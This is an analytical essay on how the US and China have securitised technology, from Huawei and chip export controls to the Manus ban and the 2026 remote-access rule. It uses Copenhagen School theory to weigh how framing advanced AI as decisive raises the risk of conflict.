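# Securitisation of US–China technology relations and the conflict risk of treating advanced AI as decisive

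## What it means to securitise a technology

To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to survival, so that an audience accepts measures it would otherwise refuse. Over the past decade the United States and China have securitised one technology after another, including telecoms equipment, computer chips and now artificial intelligence. Parts of both governments say that advanced AI, meaning today's most capable systems and the much stronger ones developers hope to build, could settle the contest between the two countries. A government that believes this has a motive to hold its rival back, and the rival has a motive to respond. Scholars and officials disagree about whether such moves could lead to sabotage, a military crisis or war.

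The term "securitisation" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. The two set out the theory with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Wæver's earlier *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word performs an action, as making a bet or a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Appeals to survival give this claim its force because a state that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide any other question, so a threat to sovereignty takes priority over other issues.

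### The theory step by step

*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) revises a scale from the 1998 book that classes issues as nonpoliticised, politicised or securitised. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, could fall into any of these categories. To a network engineer, it may be only a supplier whose base stations must meet a specification, which would make it nonpoliticised. It would be politicised when legislators treat it as a commercial rival and argue about its subsidies and market share, with several possible policies and time to debate them. It would be securitised when officials deal with it at speed, and in ways that may break the normal rules.

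The United States took that step most visibly in May 2019, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the supply chain for information and communications technology. Trump was the securitising actor, the person or body that claims there is a threat. Ministers, generals, companies and experts can also be securitising actors, though they do not all have the same authority. In *Huawei, 5G and Security*, Friis and Lysne apply the theory to the dispute over fifth-generation mobile networks and treat the United States as a whole as the securitising actor.

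The actor must name something whose survival is at stake, which the theorists call the referent object. It is usually the state or the nation. In the White House order *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, Trump pointed to networks that hold sensitive information, carry the digital economy and support critical infrastructure and emergency services. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that a network becomes a plausible object of security politics when speakers tie its failure to the fate of society, the economy or the state.

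Trump found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in this technology for malicious purposes, including economic and industrial espionage. Espionage alone rarely threatens a country's existence, but the order also used stronger language. Courthouse News identified the phrase "potentially catastrophic effects" as the justification for declaring an emergency, and noted that the order did not name Huawei.

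A securitising move fails unless an audience accepts the claim. As Stritzel (2007) summarises the theory in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, the actor can only propose and the audience decides. He also finds this the vaguest part of the theory, since an analyst often cannot tell which audience counts or when it has been persuaded. The Huawei case supports this criticism. An American president can declare an emergency without a vote in Congress, so at home it was enough that Congress and the courts let the measure stand. Abroad, Washington had to persuade allied governments, which choose their own suppliers. Stritzel also asks how the model applies when the speaker is a dictator. Wæver partly answers this in his account of communist Eastern Europe, where power rested on a worldview shared by a small inner circle and collapsed in 1989 when that circle stopped believing in it. By analogy,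 the audience that matters most in China may be within the Communist Party's leadership, where outsiders can observe little of it.

The Copenhagen School lists three conditions that help a claim succeed: the speaker follows the usual form of a security argument, holds a position of authority, and can point to features of the alleged threat that make it believable. Because of the third condition, the theory considers the features of the alleged threat as well as what people say about it. Friis and Lysne argue that the technical features of 5G made securitisation more likely than with 4G.

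Exceptional measures follow acceptance of the threat. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) announced that the executive order declared a national emergency and prohibited transactions in technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, wherever the secretary of commerce found a threat to national security. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Information Security* (2019) reported at the same time that the department would put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which firms may not ship controlled American goods without a licence. The emergency outlasted the dispute that led to it and, through annual renewal, has become part of ordinary administration. In a Federal Register notice, the president continued it for another year from May 2025, six years after the first declaration, still citing an "unusual and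 extraordinary threat".

Institutions of this kind are also the best sign that a securitisation has worked. The 1998 book had dismissed cyber security as a failed attempt at securitisation by the Pentagon, with no wider effects. Eleven years later Hansen and Nissenbaum judged that cyber security had been successfully securitised, citing a presidential commission, a prominent place in the Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy and a NATO-backed centre in Estonia.

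Writers on AI often use "securitisation" more loosely. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, apply it to AI's general rise from a technical side issue to an object of priority, and sometimes urgent, intervention, which includes the European Union's product rules as well as military matters. Their study also shows how badly the key word translates into Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". They measured which words appear within a few words of each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025, and found *anquan* most closely associated with "stability", while "safety" in the American texts was associated with "robustness" and "reliability". Word counts in governance documents are only weak evidence of what leaders fear, but an American and a Chinese official who agree that AI must be "safe" may have different dangers in mind.

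### Hyper-securitisation and desecuritisation

Buzan introduced the term hyper-securitisation in 2004 to describe "a tendency both to exaggerate threats and to resort to excessive countermeasures". Hansen and Nissenbaum, who quote this definition, applied the term to cyber security but dropped the part about exaggeration. They reasoned that calling a threat exaggerated implies that somebody knows its true size, and that in practice people use the label for warnings that failed to convince.

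They kept a type of scenario in which everything fails at once and each failure causes the next. In the telecoms case, a hidden flaw in switching equipment might let a foreign state shut down a country's phones during a crisis. Payments would stop, hospitals and the power grid would falter, and the armed forces would be unable to coordinate. No cyber disaster on this scale had occurred when Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote. Nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but those who warned of cyber attack had to borrow from another war and speak of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Without a precedent, the speaker can be accused of exaggerating, but the size of the imagined loss makes the warning frightening to ignore, and nobody can prove that the disaster could not happen. Warnings about machines far more capable than people have much the same form.

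Buzan's original sense is harder to apply because it requires an estimate of the threat from someone other than the people raising the alarm. It also matters more for the risk of conflict, because excessive countermeasures harm a rival regardless of the rhetoric used to justify them.

Desecuritisation moves an issue out of the language of survival and back into ordinary politics or bargaining. Wæver takes from Egbert Jahn the idea of turning threats into challenges, and his main example is European détente. Communist governments in Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the regime. Willy Brandt and other West German leaders reasoned that if they first accepted the status quo, those governments would lose some of their excuses for repression, and change would become easier. Wæver credits détente with softening the Eastern systems but does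 not claim that it brought about the revolutions of 1989.

For Huawei, desecuritisation might mean that a government tests the company's equipment, keeps it out of the most sensitive parts of the network and negotiates over the rest in trade talks. The government could still consider Huawei a risk, but it would manage that risk by ordinary means.

### Whether the threat is real

The main objection to the theory is that it cannot distinguish real threats from invented ones. Stritzel traces this to the philosopher J. L. Austin, from whom Wæver took the idea of a speech act. A promise, for example, can succeed or fail, but it is not true or false. Wæver treated security claims the same way, so he studied what claiming a threat brings about rather than whether the threat exists. The Copenhagen School therefore cannot help a minister who is deciding whether to buy Huawei's equipment and wants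 to know if Beijing could use it to eavesdrop or shut down the network.

The gap matters because such claims have been badly wrong before. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) cites the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

Wæver's reply, which E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes from a 2011 work, is that "securityness" is a quality of how people handle threats, not of the threats themselves. Describing something as a security threat can therefore change what governments do even when the claim is well founded. Suppose engineers found a deliberate back door in Huawei's equipment. The government would still have to choose between a repair, a prosecution, a negotiation and a ban under emergency powers, and treating the back door as a matter of survival would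 make the ban more likely. Duck of Minerva's *The Short Termist Cost of Security* (2014) responds to a related complaint, that the theory doesn't help policymakers. It argues that the theory lets them weigh the long-term drawbacks of judging so many matters in security terms.

The security claim about AI has serious grounds. The literature that He and Heeks review points out that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that digital technology is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and that states and defence contractors have invested heavily in it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that the security framing will become increasingly accurate if systems come close to providing decisive military advantages. It also notes that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes, which makes it harder for the audience to check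 the claim just as the stakes rise. Wæver's reply therefore fairly defends the theory's purpose but leaves the minister's question open. Judging whether an AI policy is excessive requires separate evidence about what AI can do.

### Four terms from strategy and AI

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response, even if neither wants a fight. If Washington cuts Huawei off from American chips to protect American networks, Beijing may conclude that its industry depends on a hostile supplier and act accordingly. Scholars disagree about when such exchanges escalate into a spiral of mutual suspicion.

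Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. No agreed test exists for AGI, so two governments could assess the same system and disagree about whether the race to build AGI is over.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could take over much of the work of building better AI. Others expect a long gap between the two, or doubt that superintelligence will come at all.

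A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Better fighter aircraft or more accurate missiles do not normally provide one, because an opponent can still resist or retaliate. Whether AI could provide such a lead is disputed, but a government can act on the belief that it could.

### From framing to conflict

These ideas form a causal chain. Officials, companies or experts frame AI as a matter of national survival. Leaders come to believe it and adopt policies they would otherwise have avoided, such as cutting off a rival's supply of chips, relaxing safety rules at home or preparing sabotage. The rival's leaders then interpret those policies as self-protection or as aggression, and their interpretation raises or lowers the risk of conflict.

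Any step in this chain can fail. People use the language of security for many purposes and may not believe it themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the national-security frame throughout the submissions on the US government's AI Action Plan from large AI companies, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. Amazon, for example, invoked national security to argue for open markets rather than confrontation.

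Even where the belief exists, it does not determine policy. The same paper argues that the frame turns choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival", and regulation, trade or cooperation with the rival can then come to look like surrender. But budgets, courts, allies, and exporters who want to keep their customers all push policy in the other direction.

A rival may see a security measure very differently from the state that imposes it. The White House presented the 2019 order as protection against foreign adversaries. Beijing, He and Heeks report, has attacked American technology restrictions as the product of a "cold war mentality" and vowed to counter what it calls containment. A state that feels contained can still respond by building its own chips or by bargaining, and the dispute over Huawei did not lead to fighting. But nobody thought that having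 the best telecoms equipment would let a state dominate all others. Leaders who believed this about AI might judge waiting to be more dangerous than a confrontation.

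## How technology restrictions and counter-restrictions built up

The United States and China had been restricting each other's technology for years before officials on either side spoke of AGI. The two governments cited trade-secret theft, sanctions evasion, espionage, Chinese weapons programmes and, in China's case, dependence on foreign suppliers. Each round of restrictions created rules and offices, and the later measures on AI built on them.

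### From industrial policy to blacklists

The dispute began over Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that China's State Council published in May 2015. The plan selected ten sectors for state support, including information technology, robotics and aerospace. It aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and key materials by 2025, and its opening lines tied strong manufacturing to national security. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative described the plan as an attempt to displace American firms, aided by forced technology transfer and cyber theft. Washington imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods that July, and Beijing imposed tariffs on a similar value of American goods the same day. Chinese leaders then stopped promoting the plan, and Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his 2019 annual report to the legislature, but they continued to fund the same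 industries.

The case of ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival of Huawei, started as law enforcement. ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had broken sanctions by shipping American equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and banned American firms from supplying it for seven years. Days later, Xi Jinping toured a chip plant in Wuhan and compared chips to the human heart. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. Trump then settled the matter with Xi as part of wider trade bargaining, and ZTE got its supplies back in July in return for paying a $1 billion fine and replacing its management. Congress, however, barred federal agencies from buying ZTE or Huawei equipment.

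Huawei's place on the Entity List stopped American firms from supplying it without a licence, but the company could still have its own chip designs made in Taiwan. In 2020 the Commerce Department closed that route by extending its export controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools or software. This kind of control, called a "foreign direct product rule", lets Washington regulate goods that never enter the United States. The later controls on AI chips also rely on this kind of rule.

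Beijing responded mainly by adopting similar legal tools. Within weeks of Huawei's listing it announced an "unreliable entity list" for foreign firms, and by early 2021 it had an Export Control Law and new security reviews of foreign investment. It used these powers sparingly at first, and put more money and attention into self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign suppliers in critical technologies.

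### Chips against minerals

On 7 October 2022 the United States widened its export controls from named companies to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China and the tools to make advanced chips there, and would refuse them by default. In a later notice BIS described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

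China complained to the World Trade Organization, then imposed its own restrictions on purchases and mineral exports. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, posed serious network security risks, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. From August the commerce ministry required exporters to obtain a licence to ship gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, again on national security grounds.

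The United States revised its chip export controls in October 2023, largely in response to what sellers and buyers had done since the 2022 rules. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had made versions for China with slower links between chips, which kept them under the 2022 limit. BIS therefore dropped link speed as a test and instead measured performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) lists the other additions: more chipmaking tools, 13 more companies on the Entity List, and licence requirements for 43 countries through which chips might reach China. Three days later Beijing announced export licensing for graphite, a battery material.

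The next exchange was faster and harsher. On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and issued further rules, including *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The measures targeted China's capacity to make advanced chips for weapons, AI and high-end computing, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) calls the ban retaliation and cites a US government estimate that China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

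In its last weeks, the Biden administration added two more rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set extra checks for chip factories and packaging firms after chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another customer were found in a Huawei AI processor. BIS's much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put AI chips under a worldwide licensing system and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some advanced models, meaning the learned numbers that make a trained model work.

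Beijing's most effective reply was to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. It put seven of them under export control in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Chinese officials cited national security and non-proliferation, though the timing points to retaliation. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

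In late September BIS issued its "affiliates rule", under which any company at least half owned by listed entities would automatically face the same restrictions (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Previously, the restrictions applied only to entities named on the list. In October China widened its rare-earth controls and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (The Straits Times, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). It also claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, closely copying the method the United States had used against Huawei. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and suspended many of these measures for a year.

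### The Manus decision

The truce covered tariffs and minerals but not the ownership of AI companies. On 27 April 2026 China prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out long tasks on its own, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, so on paper an American company was buying a Singaporean one.

China based its claim to jurisdiction over Meta's purchase of Manus on the product's Chinese origins. Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots Jurisdiction in the Meta Manus Transaction*, written from the viewpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the early work to a Beijing company founded in 2022. The firm moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025 and announced the sale to Meta that December, for a reported price of about $2.5 billion. Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity that a foreign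 investor conducts "directly or indirectly" within China. Chambers argues that the word "indirectly" let the regulator treat the purchase of an offshore company as the purchase of a Chinese project, and notes that the decision refers to the "Manus project" and never to shares in a particular firm.

The official text, issued by the security review office under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, contains almost nothing else. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission neither named Meta nor explained the ban. The next day the foreign ministry added only that China makes such decisions in accordance with laws and regulations, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese foreign ministry says decisions regarding foreign investment made in accordance with* (2026). The parties cannot appeal the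 ban.

China's regulator gave no reasons for blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus, so outsiders have had to infer its motive. Dylan Loh, a political scientist quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), thought Beijing wanted to stop talent, data and technology from leaking away, and that it was prepared to "securitise the AI space". Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, placed the decision in the context of an international AI competition "entering a white-hot stage". The title of its piece, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*, was meant to reassure founders. Chambers also sees industrial protection as a motive, along with a warning to start-ups that develop in China and then move abroad to sell themselves. These motives are compatible, and the decision does not show which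 mattered most. It is an odd securitisation by the Copenhagen School's standards, because the regulator took an exceptional measure without publicly arguing for it.

Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks China's ban on Meta's purchase of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in the country's AI sector under the 2021 review rules. Meta maintained that the deal had complied with the law, but in August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some data from the period of joint ownership. Beijing had also tightened its oversight of Chinese investment abroad from 1 July, according to Cheng (2026) in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*.

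### The remote access rule

American controls also had a gap. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. A company in Beijing that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent time on them in Malaysia and train a model remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, demand for the chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres served Chinese customers.

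BIS moved to close the gap with an interim final rule, one that takes effect while the public can still comment on it. It posted the rule on 16 November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The official announcement, BIS (2026), gives the purpose as ensuring that nobody can circumvent existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The new requirements apply at several points in the supply chain:

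- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch estimate that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays.
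- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.
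- Chip factories face tighter limits when they work for designers whom BIS has not approved.

Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so a Chinese shopping site can still rent chips to rank its goods.

The legal basis for restricting rented computing is contestable. BIS claims that its October 2023 rule already covered it, which would mean that companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice may have been breaking the law for three years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for a new statute to give it this power, apparently assuming it did not already have it.

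The announcement also changed the terminology. Its title refers to "American Super Intelligence Technology" and its text to "super intelligence (SI) chips", although earlier rules called the same hardware advanced computing items. Officials had built the controls to address one declared danger, Chinese military modernisation, and could apply them to a larger one without changing how they worked.

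China objected at once. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and breaking with what the two presidents had agreed. It also invoked security to justify retaliating, threatening countermeasures to protect China's own "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, however, the commerce ministry extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

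### Why the measures pile up

Restrictions built up partly because the category "dual-use", which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, has no clear limit. A chip that trains a translation system can also train one that identifies targets. The tools that make the chip, the factory that uses those tools and the data centre that rents out the computing power also have both uses. BIS has extended its controls along this supply chain in stages since 2022. Morrison Foerster now describes the effort as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes". Beijing has also stretched the label, and its controls on dual-use items include graphite and industrial diamonds.

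Firms also adapt, and each adaptation becomes a reason for another rule. Nvidia's slower chips led to the density test, purchases through subsidiaries led to the affiliates rule, and rented computing led to the rule of November 2026. The officials who enforce a control see its gaps and are blamed when someone uses one. BIS said the 2023 revision was needed to "close loopholes", and it described the remote access rule as a logical extension of existing controls. This reasoning is sound given the original purpose, because a ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can rent the same ones across a border. The accumulation of rules therefore need not mean that anyone is exaggerating the threat. But the process has no stopping point until either the purpose or the estimate of the danger changes.

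Domestic politics makes it politically risky to ease restrictions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused the Commerce Department of failing to keep advanced chips from China, and Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the remote access rule through. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, which relays both reports, quotes the Chinese academic Chen Hong as saying that political pressure and struggles between departments were driving the policy. He has an obvious interest in that reading, but BIS's announcement gives it some support by describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign of a split inside the government.

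A measure also becomes useful in negotiations. Now that Washington has suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for rare earths, repealing it outright would give up leverage without getting anything in return.

### Reversals

The United States has sometimes eased its restrictions. In 2018 it lifted a ban that would have put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of business, and it has backed down several times since. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. A November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights.

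Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law in January by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The rule set strict conditions: shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users. Supporters of such sales argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to build their own chip industry.

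Beijing was wary of the offer of American chips. In July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker model, the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks. Nvidia denied that it had any back door. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the regulator had told large Chinese technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Easing American restrictions can therefore fail to reassure China if it has already concluded that depending on American chips is dangerous.

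The truces have covered more measures but have only suspended them. Under the Busan agreement, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and port measures, while China suspended its October 2025 controls and, separately, the minerals ban. In November 2026 the two sides renewed these suspensions for only about two months. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China also extended its pause on export controls for 16 American entities and on measures against 11 companies on the unreliable entity list. The underlying law stayed in place, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that Beijing's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remain (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

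Trust in the deal was low by then. Bessent had urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and a former senior American official told The National that some in government thought Beijing had "overpromised and underdelivered". In late November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. The boards of trade and investment that the two governments agreed on in 2026 provide a permanent forum for settling such complaints, but they did not prevent the remote access rule. At the start of December, the rare-earth and tariff suspensions were due to expire on 10 January 2027 and the minerals suspension on 27 January.

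These cases weaken the idea that restrictions only tighten. Leaders have reversed restrictions when they could present the reversal as a deal and when the restrictions were hurting their own firms or allies. They could quickly restore most of what they gave up. The main exception was the diffusion rule, and the document that repealed it also introduced new controls.

### Whether the controls slowed China

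The declared aim of the restrictions concerned Chinese military power, about which there is little public evidence. There is more evidence about chips, but it is mixed.

The controls seem to have limited China's production of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Kessler had a stake in the policy, but Chinese developers have complained of shortages too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The growth of rented computing in Southeast Asia supports his account, since Chinese firms would have had less reason to seek American chips abroad if domestic ones had been as good and as plentiful.

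China also made progress in replacing foreign technology. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights found a processor in a new Huawei phone that was more advanced than the 2022 controls were meant to allow. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made it with foreign equipment, so it was evidence of what a Chinese factory could do with imported tools but little evidence of progress on Chinese-made ones. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of the slower Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. This is evidence of its skill in working under constraint, and also of a gap in the first version of the controls, which had allowed the sale of those chips.

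It is harder to say how much of this substitution the controls caused. China set its 70 per cent target in 2015, before the controls existed, so it would have spent heavily on chips anyway. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies that buy chips more than that of the state, because phone makers and cloud companies that had preferred foreign parts now had to plan for losing them. The evidence up to 2025 suggests that the controls limited how much computing power China could get in the short run and gave it more reason to do without American suppliers in the long run. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, and the remote access rule is too recent to judge.

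China's mineral controls helped pressure Washington into backing down in the 2025 trade war, as The Business Times notes, and American officials have since urged other large economies to find suppliers outside China.

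## How the United States came to frame AI as a race it must win

American officials justified the first chip controls by citing China's military programmes. The larger claim, that one country could win at AI outright and that losing would be a disaster, came mostly from technology executives, advisory commissions and researchers who expected AGI soon. The Biden and Trump administrations adopted different versions of this claim, which led them to different policies on chips.

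### The first warnings

American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by Transformer, reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that called the contest at least as important as the space race. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018, when talk of an AI arms race was already common in the American press.

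Some technology executives cited competition with China early on to seek public money or avoid new rules. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones.

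The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, gave the claim official standing. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report of 2021 the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking tools. The argument carried more authority from a commission with a mandate from Congress than from a company asking for money, although executives whose firms sold computing services to the government had helped to write it.

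### As large a lead as possible

The commission had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that kind of target at a summit organised by Schmidt's new think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. He said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. A government with this goal, unlike one seeking a fixed lead, never reaches a point where it can stop, and it will count any Chinese progress as an American loss. The Commerce Department issued its sweeping chip controls three weeks later.

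Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls grew out of two lines of thought. AI safety researchers had proposed restricting computing hardware to control AI development, and at first worried about misuse by anyone. Foreign policy officials were looking for choke points, technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022 the general worry about misuse became a worry about China. Several officials who drove the policy had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford.

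It is less clear how far AGI motivated the 2022 controls. Transformer counts it as a partial motive, but also reports that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, a month after the controls. Policy circles in Washington then took up the beliefs that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. In January 2025 Axios journalists wrote that every background conversation with Biden's top staff "came back to China".

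Some of the people who helped spread these beliefs wanted AI development to slow down. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that by saying world-changing AI was imminent, they gave the companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to see the technology as critical to national survival. His complaint is plausible, because a government warned that a machine could overpower humanity can also infer how powerful the machine's owner might become.

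### Survival and a new Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote these passages in *Against racing to AGI* as a good statement of the case for racing, though they oppose his conclusions.

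Aschenbrenner's essay closely fits the Copenhagen School's model of securitisation. It presented the free world as under threat because the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the value of AGI and try to build it first. The exceptional measures it proposed were a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power plants, and a national project that would bring AGI development under government control. Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI gave him some authority. He soon gained a financial interest as well, by launching a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion. The fund does not show that he wrote the essay to make money, since people often invest in what they believe.

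The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought a similar proposal to Congress that November. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China, and leaders of both parties choose its members. Two of them, Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller, explain in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the commission's job is to point Congress to dangers that have not yet made headlines.

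The commission can only advise, and Congress did not set up the programme. But its recommendation put AGI, a term until then used mainly by AI companies and researchers, into an official report on China. The comparison to the Manhattan Project also assumed that China might build AGI first. The original project began partly because of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and the Allies later found that Germany had been nowhere near doing so.

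### Winning by selling

On the day of his inauguration in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. The next day Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". David Sacks, whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, said DeepSeek's success showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held back American companies regardless of whether China would restrain its own.

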